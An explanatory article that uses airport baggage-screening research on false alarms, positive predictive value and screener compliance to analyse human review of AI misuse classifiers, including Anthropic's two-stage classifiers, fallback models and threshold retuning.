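# Human override of AI misuse classifiers: what airport baggage screening research teaches

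## How bags and chatbot requests are screened

A misuse classifier is an automated system that checks whether a request to an AI model, or the model's answer, falls into a forbidden or restricted category, such as help with building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Companies that offer AI models to the public run these classifiers on their traffic. Some of what the classifiers flag is harmless, and eventually a person has to decide which flags to uphold, clear or escalate. Airports have screened bags this way for decades. Software marks suspicious areas in X-ray images, and screeners decide how to respond. Psychologists have measured how those screeners behave.

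An airport screener is looking at an image of a cabin bag in which software has drawn a red frame around a laptop, while passengers wait. At an AI company, a reviewer is reading a conversation flagged by a biology classifier, in which a user asks how a genetic change would affect the way a virus assembles its outer shell. People who work on gene therapy ask such questions, but someone who wants a more dangerous virus might ask them too. Both the screener and the reviewer know that the software raises false alarms, and very likely neither has ever encountered a real attacker. When should they override the software, and what happens to the safeguard if they do so often?

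Much depends on what the machine has already decided when the baggage screener or chatbot reviewer steps in, and on whether another check follows.

### A cabin bag

CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre that studies security screening, describes how cabin baggage is screened. A belt carries the bag into an X-ray machine, and most current machines produce views from more than one angle. An explosives detection system for cabin baggage (EDSCB) then analyses the image and draws red frames around areas that may contain explosives.

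The software covers only explosives. Screeners still have to find guns and knives, as well as some complete bombs that the software misses. A complete home-made bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and wires, and well-trained screeners recognise those parts reliably. They need the software most for a bare block of explosive, which has none of those parts and often looks like a harmless lump of organic material.

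Most countries use an automated decision after an alarm, which means that every bag with an alarm goes to secondary search and the screener cannot clear it from the image. Others use on-screen alarm resolution, where the screener studies the same X-ray image and sends the bag to secondary search only if the framed area seems to be a real threat. Secondary search, in which a second screener opens the bag or tests it for traces of explosive, is the step that produces new evidence.

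On-screen resolution is meant to keep checkpoints moving. European rules require a high detection rate, and manufacturers meet it by accepting more false alarms, which CASRA puts at 6 to 20 for every 100 bags. Opening one bag in five would slow a checkpoint too much, so some authorities let screeners clear some alarms on screen before anyone opens a bag. However, CASRA found in experiments that screeners who do this also dismiss many true alarms.

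Even after correctly dismissing the frame around the laptop, the operator has to search the rest of the image. The National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, warned in its 1999 review of American equipment, *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security*, that a passenger could pack something known to cause a false alarm to draw attention away from a smaller, real threat. The Council also noted that a bag with an alarm is more likely to contain explosives than a bag without one, which makes clearing it dangerous. It added that operators need managers who will back them when they hold a bag.

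The National Research Council's most serious complaint was that the Federal Aviation Administration certified the machine alone. When an operator had to resolve the alarms, combined performance sometimes fell well below the certified figure, which was therefore only an upper bound. The council wanted the agency to certify operator and machine together, with known probabilities of catching threats and of clearing harmless bags. Published figures for AI misuse detection have the same gap, because they cover the classifiers but not the people who review their output.

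### Four rates

A table of counts is the easiest way to distinguish the four numbers that describe any such system. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 bags contain explosives. That share is close to what screeners at a checkpoint see, but only because of testing, since real explosives hardly ever turn up. Airports insert stored images of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags (threat image projection) and send testers through with simulated bombs. Together, these tests bring explosives to 1 or 2 in every 100 images. Suppose also that the software alarms on 86% of the explosives and 20% of the harmless bags, as CASRA assumed for multi-view equipment of the time.

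| | Alarm | No alarm | All bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| All bags | 2,066 | 7,934 | 10,000 |

The *hit rate* is the share of real threats that the machine flags, here 86 out of 100, or 86%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 1,980 out of 9,900, or 20%. *Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of all items that are real threats, here 1%. The *positive predictive value*, or PPV, is the share of flagged items that are real threats, here 86 out of 2,066, or about 4%.

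People easily confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false. In this table the first is 20% and the second is 96%. The hit rate and the false alarm rate belong to the machine at a given setting, while the PPV depends on the traffic as well. With hit rate *h*, false alarm rate *f* and prevalence *p*,

PPV = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If only 10 of the 10,000 bags held explosive, the same machine at the same setting would have a PPV of about 0.4%. A screener or reviewer facing an alarm would most like to know the PPV, but it is the hardest of the four to find out because someone must first determine which items were flagged correctly.

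### A request to a chatbot

The best-documented AI example is the family of Constitutional Classifiers that the developer Anthropic runs on its Claude models. They are named after the "constitution" that staff write, a list in ordinary language of what the system should allow and what it should stop. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of recipes for mustard, which are allowed, and recipes for mustard gas, which are not. A Claude model then generates many sample requests and answers for every category in the constitution, and engineers train the classifiers on those. To reduce false alarms, they add harmless queries written by a contractor.

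According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the constitution distinguishes prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and a middle category of uses that could be permissible but relate to the threats the company worries about. ("AI Safety Level 3" is Anthropic's name for the stricter protections it first applied to Claude Opus 4.) The virus question belongs in the middle category. Staff therefore make the first human decision long before anyone sends a request, when they decide where to draw the line through the ambiguous material.

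The version that Anthropic published in February 2025 used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The refusal figure is rough because it amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic noted that the difference was not statistically significant. The added computing cost was a stronger objection, because a company that wants to check every message needs a check that costs almost nothing.

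The January 2026 version works in two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the first as a linear probe. While a language model composes an answer, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The probe uses a weighted sum of those numbers to score how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the paper estimates that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

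To limit false alarms, the engineers train the probe with its score averaged over a window of 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger it. A harmful and a harmless conversation may also begin identically, while the training label covers the whole exchange, so the engineers give most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most harmful. The probe is then not penalised for giving a low score to the innocent opening of a harmful conversation, but it is penalised heavily for a confident false alarm. This is sensible in a system where a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

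If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a small Claude model trained as a classifier. It evaluates the request and answer together because the meaning of an answer often depends on the question. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Combining them works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Any second check, including human review, adds nothing if it errs on the same cases as the first.

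Cunningham and colleagues measured the system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025, in a "shadow" deployment that scored real exchanges without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99 of every 100 flags, so the full system would have refused 0.05% of traffic. The first stage can flag exchanges on weak suspicion because a false alarm there uses only a little extra computing and the user never notices. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, so it would be poorly suited to making the final decision on biologists' requests.

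Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first version, with a compute overhead of about 1%. The saving in compute is real, but the drop in refusals looks smaller in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of four of their own systems.

| System | Refusals on production traffic | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries |
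|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 | 0.0089 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 0.036% | 27.8 | 0.0088 |
| Two stages, with the probe | 0.050% | 3.5 | 0.0051 |

The new system refused about a third fewer requests than the older design in this table. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer, but they cost more to run, and testers defeated them more often. A refusal rate means little without something like a hit rate beside it, because anyone can lower the refusal rate by moving the threshold. The nearest available substitute for a hit rate is the testers' results. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

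In the paper, the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system refused, including harmful ones, so it is not quite a false alarm rate, although Anthropic describes it as the rate of refusal on harmless queries. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false alarm rate can hardly be much above 0.05%. Nobody can calculate the PPV until someone has read the refused exchanges and established which were real threats, and it could be near zero even with a refusal rate of 0.05%.

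### After the flag

In the 2025 design, a flag led to a block, which stopped the answer and gave the user a refusal. The model may also refuse without a classifier, because it was trained to. Newer models have a softer outcome, the fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the older Claude Opus 4.8 handled requests that the classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. The user received a notice when this happened. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Fable 5 can be set to refuse such requests instead.

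A fallback makes a false alarm less harmful, because the biologist gets a decent answer rather than none. The developer can therefore flag more requests. Anthropic acknowledged that it tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and sent most questions on biology and chemistry to the weaker model, including harmless ones. In its early data, fewer than 5% of sessions had any fallback. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%, because a session may contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover far more subjects. Even so, the screening did become broader. A fallback lowers the stakes of judging whether a person is dangerous, but unlike a secondary search at the airport, it produces no new evidence for that judgment.

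Up to this point, no human has read the conversation. Anthropic compares the second stage, which is also automated, to a manager who receives doubtful requests from the first stage. In airport terms, the second classifier does the on-screen alarm resolution, and the block is an automated decision. People decided in advance about categories and thresholds: how much traffic the probe should pass on, what score should trigger an intervention, and whether that intervention should be a refusal or a fallback.

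People review individual cases later. Anthropic runs a second set of monitors on stored conversations. These perform better than the live classifiers because they have more time and computing power, but they cannot stop an answer that has already been sent. Anthropic uses them to estimate how often harmful exchanges get through and how often the classifiers stop legitimate ones. For Fable 5 and models of similar ability, the company keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly so that staff can find attacks spread over many requests and identify false alarms. It logs every instance of human access to this traffic. In its 2025 account of the first classifiers, Anthropic also mentioned that it could watch for users who repeatedly set them off and investigate those users more closely.

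The reviewer from the opening example works at this stage. The user with the virus question has already received a weaker answer, or none. The remaining questions are whether the flag was right, whether the account deserves a closer look, and whether the case should go into the next round of training. The reviewer can reread the same text, as a screener looks again at the same image, or can look for new evidence, such as the rest of the account's history, the user's employer, or an explanation from the user. Rereading corresponds to on-screen resolution, and looking for new evidence corresponds to secondary search. The two may well differ as much in value as they do at a checkpoint.

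The reviewer also has one advantage over the screener, since no passenger is waiting at the belt, but a high volume of cases can cancel that advantage. If a model handled a million exchanges a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% would give the reviewers 500 cases a day.

Besides refusing a flagged request, a company can suspend the user's account or, in the gravest cases, report someone who appears to be planning to hurt people to the police. The deployment section of Anthropic's 2025 report covers neither step, although a mistake in either direction does far more harm here than a mistaken refusal. A biologist who is wrongly reported may have to explain a research question to a detective, whereas a wrong refusal only withholds an answer. If a reviewer wrongly clears someone who is planning violence, that person can keep using the chatbot.

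### The position in December 2026

OpenAI also uses two tiers, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, but its first tier is a fast topic classifier that sends only biology-related content to a second check, which takes more compute. Anthropic's probe looks from the start for exchanges that seem like attempts at misuse. A topic filter is easier to explain and probably harder to evade by rewording, but it will flag every student with biology homework. A second tier can separate the homework from the rest, so these flags do harm only when the topic alone decides the outcome, as it nearly did when Fable 5 launched.

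Anthropic has since built the probe and second classifier into Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that flagged cybersecurity exchanges still fall back to Opus 4.8, though less often than with Fable 5. The checks cover everything the model takes in, including stored memory, files, search results and connected tools, and any of these can trigger a fallback. This is a new complication for reviewers, because the user may not have written the text that caused the flag, and perhaps never read it.

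Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, are two forms of one underlying model, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

Three weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the disclosure and reports a six-week delay to the company's latest model. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the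 company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that whether anyone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and on how they test them. The pause follows from that view. It also shows that Anthropic thinks the problem calls for better classifiers, since it chose to wait for them when it could in principle have released the models and put more reviewers behind the existing classifiers.

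### Override, retuning and exemption

People who complain that a safeguard is too strict may be asking for any of three things. An *override* is a human decision to set aside the machine's verdict in one case, as when the screener looks at the framed laptop and lets the bag through, or the reviewer marks the virus conversation as legitimate research. *Retuning* changes the classifier's rule or threshold for all cases. Anthropic did this when it cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Retuning can also tighten a safeguard, as when engineers find a gap and retrain the classifiers to close it, which Anthropic aims to do within days to weeks. An *exemption* switches off or loosens a safeguard for a named person or group before anything is flagged. Anthropic grants exemptions through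 its verification programmes, but it keeps watching the exempt users and reserves the right to turn the classifiers back on.

These three decisions rest on different evidence. A reviewer who overrides the classifier can see the case but may know little about how often such cases turn out badly. Engineers who retune it have counts of outcomes but may not have read any particular conversation. Someone who grants an exemption knows something about the applicant but nothing about the applicant's future requests. A mistaken override affects one case, a retuning error affects everyone's traffic, and a mistaken exemption affects whatever the exempted customer does from then on.

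Retuning and exemption also affect the rates differently. CASRA simulated a detection system with a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and compared two ways of reducing the false alarm rate to 5%. The first was to use a less sensitive system, in effect retuning it, which still caught 60% of the explosives. The second was to run the original system on only a quarter of the bags, chosen using information about passengers and flights, and exempt the rest. That caught 21%. The PPV rose from 0.3 to 0.5 with the less sensitive system and stayed at 0.3 with the exemption. (These values are far above the 4% in the table of counts because explosives were much more common in the experiment than they are at a checkpoint.) The comparison puts exemptions at a disadvantage, since 21% is about a quarter of 86%, which is what choosing the bags at random would give. Better information would narrow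 the gap, and the main question about any trusted-user scheme is how much better it has to be.

In daily work, clearing individual flags blurs into retuning the classifier or granting exemptions. A reviewer who clears every flagged question about viral shells because the last forty were harmless has in effect retuned the classifier for that subject without the engineers knowing. Similarly, clearing every request from a particular university amounts to granting it an exemption that nobody approved.

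## False alarms and what a flag is worth

A reviewer who has cleared forty questions about viral shells is probably right to clear the next one. If attackers are rare enough, nearly every flag is false even when the classifier is good. A reviewer who clears everything will then hardly ever be wrong, but those few mistakes matter most because they let attackers through.

### From hit rate to PPV

With hit rate *h*, false alarm rate *f* and prevalence *p*, a machine that screens *N* items raises *hpN* true flags and *f*(1 − *p*)*N* false ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives a version of the PPV formula that is easier to think with:

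true flags / false flags = (*h* / *f*) × (*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The last term is the odds that an item is a threat before screening. A flag multiplies those odds by *h*/*f*. For baggage software with a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%, the multiplier is 4.3. If one bag in 100 contains explosives, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 23, equivalent to the PPV of about 4% in the table of counts. If one bag in 10,000 contains explosives, a flag raises the odds only to about 1 to 2,300.

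Classifiers for text can have a much better multiplier. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes Iris, an open classifier that the AI developer Reflection built for teams who review stored conversations. It scores each request or answer from 0 to 1 in each of 14 categories of harm, such as biological weapons, fraud and self-harm, and each team chooses the score that triggers a flag. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones in the company's own test, which gives a multiplier of about 15.7. The best of the seven rival models in the main comparison caught 66.1%.

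The test contained 1,479 harmful requests and 1,716 safe ones. Iris produced 1,162 true flags and at most 85 false ones, a PPV of about 93%. Harmful requests make up a much smaller share of real traffic. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, which is purely an assumption, a million requests would include 100 harmful ones. Iris would flag about 79 of them, along with about 50,000 safe requests, so about 1 flag in 640 would be real. The next table varies the assumption.

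| Assumed share of harmful requests | True flags per million requests | False flags per million requests | Real flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,860 | 49,500 | 1 in 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 786 | 49,950 | 1 in 65 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 79 | 49,995 | 1 in 640 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 50,000 | 1 in 6,400 |

The number of false flags barely changes from row to row because nearly all the requests in every row are harmless. For half the flags to be real, the false alarm rate must be about the hit rate multiplied by the prevalence. With Iris's hit rate and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, that is about one false alarm per 13,000 harmless requests.

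Anthropic's two-stage classifiers come closer to that. They would have refused 0.05% of traffic, or 5 requests in every 10,000. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, at most one of those five can be a real threat, so the PPV cannot exceed 20%. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, it cannot exceed 2%, however high the hit rate is.

The figure of 1 in 640 may be too pessimistic for Iris. Ovalle and colleagues warn that false alarm rates on live traffic may differ from those in the test. They are probably lower, because the test included harmless requests from grey areas, which most people never send to chatbots. But *Engineering Aviation Security Environments* (National Research Council, 2013), a study of the scanners that American airports use for checked luggage, notes that false alarm rates at airports could be substantially higher than in certification tests. Only a count of false alarms on real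 traffic can show whether Iris's rate is higher or lower than in the test.

Such a count is difficult because someone has to decide which flags were correct. Reflection used a panel of AI models to label its training data, and the panel disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 12% of requests. When real threats make up 0.01% of traffic, a labelling error rate of that size would produce far more mislabelled requests than there are real threats.

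Even a very accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* considered testing all donated blood for infections from a biological attack. If the test gave a false alarm on only 1 clean donation in 10,000, it would produce 1,390 false alarms a year, against about 3.7 true positives if there were one attack a year. The paper warned that a "crying wolf" mindset could then make staff less attentive to every positive result, including the true ones.

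### The cry-wolf effect

Designers usually set alarm thresholds low because missing a threat is worse than checking a false alarm. *Statistical analysis for explosives detection system test and evaluation* describes the false positive rate as "less critical" in security screening because alarms generally get further evaluation. That reasoning holds only if the people evaluating alarms take them as seriously after many false ones as they did at first.

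The *cry-wolf effect* is the tendency to ignore true alarms after many false ones. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people who experience frequent false alarms may trust the system less and respond more slowly and less often. The National Research Council suspected the same of luggage screeners, who had come to expect that the cause of an alarm was harmless. People also miss rare targets when no machine is involved, so the two effects are hard to separate at a real checkpoint. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs American airport screening, estimated that each percentage point of the false alarm rate cost the government millions of dollars a year, mainly in staff time.

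The best evidence on cabin baggage comes from *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020), which reports the experiment behind CASRA's comparison of a sensitive detection system with two ways of cutting its false alarms. In the experiment, 122 airport screeners searched simulated X-ray images for guns, knives, complete home-made bombs and bare explosives. The images showed each bag from two angles, and the screeners resolved the software's alarms on screen.

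| Simulated system | Hit rate | False alarm rate | PPV | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like current multi-view equipment | 86% | 20% | .3 | 28% |
| Less sensitive | 60% | 5% | .5 | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | .3 | 32% |

Compliance followed the PPV much more closely than it followed the false alarm rate. The first and third systems had the same PPV, and screeners complied with them at similar rates, even though the first falsely flagged four times as many harmless bags.

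Compliance of 28% is close to what a perfect screener would have shown, because only about 30% of the first system's alarms were real. But the screeners dismissed the wrong alarms. With the first system, they ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, and the screener and machine together caught fewer bare explosives than the machine would have caught alone. For complete bombs, the choice of system hardly mattered. Screeners found between 79% and 88% of those, even with software that flagged only 21%, because they could recognise the parts themselves and felt confident about it.

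However, the screeners complied more often with true alarms than with false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms at random. They also cleared most of the false alarms, so the share of harmless bags they stopped was about the same with all three systems and only slightly higher than without software. An airport that uses on-screen alarm resolution to keep the queue moving therefore achieves that, but its screeners miss many bare explosives.

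Part of the link between PPV and compliance is arithmetic. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) defines compliance as the share of alarms, true or false, to which the operator responds that a target is present. (Huegli is the Hügli of the earlier study.) A screener who always acts on 70% of true alarms and 10% of false ones will comply with 28% of alarms when the PPV is .3 and 40% when it is .5, with no change in attitude. The measured rise to 48% may therefore include a real change in behaviour, but probably a smaller one than the raw figures suggest.

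The 2025 paper also notes that people's compliance does not always correlate strongly with the trust they report. So an AI company that wants to know whether its reviewers have started to ignore the classifier should measure what they do with true flags rather than send them a questionnaire.

Hügli and colleagues also object to judging detection systems by accuracy, the share of all items that the machine classifies correctly. When most bags are harmless, a system that rarely flags anything can still be highly accurate. The PPVs of their three systems imply that roughly 9% of the images contained explosives. At that share, the first system was right about 80% of the time and the third about 88%, although the third missed four explosives out of five.

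Aviation authorities had wanted the experiment because of an earlier result with older machines that showed each bag from a single angle. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, ran two experiments with screeners from two international airports. They compared on-screen alarm resolution, an automated decision, and no software. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, so the software improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job got better at detecting both. The automated decision gave the best detection overall but also produced slightly more false alarms, which the researchers considered acceptable for an airport.

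These results also allow a second explanation for the ignored alarms, which is that screeners may not have recognized the explosives. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019) reports that the screeners in the 2018 study ignored many alarms and sometimes had difficulty telling bare explosives from harmless organic material. It shows an X-ray image with three alarms, one on an explosive and two on harmless things that look much the same. A screener might dismiss all three out of distrust, or after examining each one and seeing nothing wrong. A better PPV would help with distrust but would do little for a screener who cannot see the difference. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) later examined how task difficulty affects the value of the software.

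*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that operators who trust a system highly rely on it more. Reviewers may therefore uphold most flags because they trust the classifier, so a team can't take a high rate of upheld flags as proof that the flags are good.

The baggage experiments didn't test PPVs nearly as low as those AI reviewers face. The lowest in Hügli and colleagues' study was .3. If compliance kept tracking the PPV at lower values, which is a guess, checkpoint screeners would act on about 1 alarm in 25, and a reviewer with Iris's assumed 1 real flag in 640 would uphold almost no flags.

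### Four remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold for flagging a request. When Ovalle and colleagues lowered the share of safe requests that Iris could flag from 10% to 5%, the share of harmful requests it caught fell from 88.6% to 78.6%. If 1 in 10,000 requests were harmful, this change would halve the reviewers' work, and about 1 in 640 flags would be correct, up from 1 in 1,130.

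Tightening the limit can reduce detection much more with a different classifier, even one that performs about as well at the looser limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model given the same policy as a written instruction, caught 87.3% of harmful requests at the 10% limit, nearly as many as Iris, but only 46.6% at the 5% limit. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so there is little room to move the threshold without discarding many true flags.

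With a single threshold, detection rates can also differ widely between kinds of harm. At the 5% limit, Iris caught 81.5% of the requests about biological weapons but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. A company may well want to accept more false flags for chemical weapons to catch more of those requests.

A better detector improves the multiplier *h*/*f*, so it can reduce false alarms without letting more threats through. CASRA reports that some newer multi-view machines catch more than 80% of explosives with false alarm rates under 10%, and that computed tomography machines, which build three-dimensional images, may get below 5%. If 1 bag in 100 contained explosives, a machine with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate would have a PPV of about 14%. That is more than three times the PPV of the older equipment, but six out of seven alarms would still be false. The operators'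 training problem may also remain, since CASRA's observations at airports suggest that screeners using three-dimensional images still struggle to tell explosives from harmless organic material.

American luggage scanners were tuned to detect only some explosives, and the National Research Council argued that reducing their false alarms would also make it possible to add others. AI developers face a similar constraint, because every new category of forbidden request brings more mistakenly flagged requests for the same reviewers to read.

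Engineers can improve a detector faster if they know what sets it off. The National Research Council found that luggage scanners had many ways of recording data on false alarms, but that nobody collected or analysed the data comprehensively. Its committee could list the general causes but could not tell how much each one contributed. In *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage*, an appendix to the Council's study, committee member John Garrick proposed counting how many bags the machine cleared, how many a screener cleared on screen, how many needed a hand inspection, and how many ended with a bomb disposal team. Analysts would then trace the false alarms to causes such as cosmetics, food, shoes or the way people pack. An AI company could keep the same kind of record for its flags and learn whether its reviewers were spending most of their time on, say,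 nursing students.

Graded alarms keep the same threshold but show the operator how confident the machine is. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested them on 18 graduate students who searched simulated X-ray images of subway passengers' bags. The plain alarm had two messages, "Danger" and "Safe". The graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images where the machine had lower confidence. Zhou set the machine's accuracy at 70%, 80% or 90%, assigned six students to each level, and told them which level they had.

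At 90% reliability, the graded messages contained more information than the plain ones. In every 100 images, 24 of the 27 marked "Danger" contained a forbidden item, compared with 3 of the 7 marked "Warning". The plain alarm gave the same message for both groups. Yet the students did worse with the graded version. Zhou measured their sensitivity (*d′*), which compares hits with false alarms and is higher when people are better at telling threats from harmless items. The machine alone had a *d′* of 2.56. Students with the plain alarm scored about 11% higher than the machine, while those with the graded alarm scored 1.87. At 70% and 80% reliability, the two alarms did not differ significantly.

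With only six people per level, one or two who misunderstood the messages could have produced the result. Forbidden items also appeared in 30% of the images, far more often than in real life. The study is still a reason to test graded flags on reviewers before relying on them. Ovalle and colleagues suggest a simpler use of scores, putting the highest-scoring conversations at the front of the review queue so that reviewers don't have to interpret a confidence level. But if reviewers never finish the queue, they never read the conversations at the back, and the company has in effect raised its threshold without deciding to.

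The last remedy, which CASRA recommends when the PPV is below .5, is to give screeners clear orders to send every bag with an alarm to secondary search. Automating the decision has the same effect, and it gave the best detection in Hättenschwiler and colleagues' experiments. The PPV at a real checkpoint is far below .5, so with present equipment the recommendation would in effect abolish on-screen alarm resolution.

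The drawback of searching every flagged bag is the extra work. CASRA cites simulations in which a checkpoint could do this without more staff if the machine alarmed on about 5% of bags, but it considers 20% impractical. Even a 5% rate would be harder for an AI company to handle. If it received a million requests a day and flagged 5% of them, it would have to investigate 50,000 a day, compared with a more manageable 500 at 0.05%. A fixed instruction to act on every flag therefore suits a classifier that is already precise, or one that triggers an automatic response mild enough to impose on innocent people, such as switching them to a weaker model.

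### Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic relied on the fallback being mild when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had found in tests that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find anywhere else. A more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, and the broad one let people in other fields use the model in the meantime. As a result, biologists, patients and students faced a large number of false alarms. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

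The August retuning cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, prepared new training data and retrained the system. Fable 5 now answers most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and gives doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which has been Claude Opus 5 since the update.

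How much this improved the value of a flag depends on what was in the 85% of requests that are no longer flagged. If all of them were harmless, the classifier still flags every threat it did before, and the PPV is almost seven times as high. If the classifier also catches 85% fewer threats, the PPV did not change. The truth is surely much closer to the first case, because Anthropic retrained the classifier to make finer distinctions rather than just raising the threshold on the old one.

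Still, outsiders have to take this largely on trust. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. The announcement gives no hit rate, PPV or estimate of missed threats for either version.

Even a published PPV would need careful reading, because Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive when the request falls outside the categories the classifier is supposed to block. A vaccine researcher's question about virology falls inside those categories, so the flag is correct by that standard even though the researcher is no threat to anyone. A classifier could therefore have a PPV of 95% for forbidden topics and nearly zero for dangerous people. Engineers need the first figure to retune the classifier, but a reviewer deciding whether to suspend an account needs the second.

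### A threshold set by clinicians' time

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to showing the downsides of changing a threshold. The study examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. It looked for users at risk of suicide or self-harm who had received no crisis resources, such as a helpline number. A language model judged every conversation four times. In the first batch of 10,000, from September 2025, a single positive judgement was enough to flag a conversation.

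That produced 576 flags. Ash's own safety classifier had already caught 300 of these conversations, and psychologists reviewed the other 276. They confirmed a risk in 45, or about one in six. The psychologists couldn't keep up with so many false flags, so for the December batch of 10,000 the researchers required three positive judgements out of four. This time the psychologists reviewed only 68 conversations and confirmed a risk in 35, or about one in two.

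The number of confirmed cases fell by ten, while the amount of reading fell by three quarters. The two batches come from different months, so the stricter threshold may not be responsible for all ten. To check what the threshold might miss, the researchers went back to the 318 September conversations that had received only one or two positive judgements, too few to count as flags under the new rule. They found no confirmed case in which a user at risk had gone without crisis resources. When a sample of *n* contains no failures, a common rule puts the highest plausible failure rate at about 3/*n*, which here is 0.94%. That figure is a little optimistic, because the psychologists read only 276 September conversations in total and so cannot have read all 318. The researchers must have counted some as safe because the other classifier had caught them.

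The researchers also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the software's results. Six of them, or 1%, contained a real risk. Under the stricter rule, the judge flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations, for a PPV of 54.5%. Almost half of its flags were false even though it correctly passed 99.2% of the harmless conversations. With the same error rates and an assumed prevalence of 1 in 10,000, only about 1 flag in 85 would be real.

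AI companies could use both checks on misuse classifiers by reading one sample of conversations that scored just below the threshold and another drawn at random from all traffic. But the random sample would have to be far larger. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were a real threat, reviewers would need to read about 60,000 to find as many real cases as the clinicians found in 600. The people reviewers were looking for would also be trying to look harmless, unlike most of Ash's users.

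## Why trained people miss rare threats

A reviewer who reads 60,000 conversations to find six real threats has to recognise each threat after thousands of harmless conversations. People do this badly, even with good training and plenty of time. They miss targets more often when targets are rare, which is called the *prevalence effect*. This differs from the *vigilance decrement*, in which detection falls the longer someone works on a monotonous task. A break can restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it doesn't lead someone who has never met a real attacker to expect one in the next conversation.

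### Experiments with rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School and two colleagues measured the prevalence effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage task. Volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, with no time limit on each image. When the share of images containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016).

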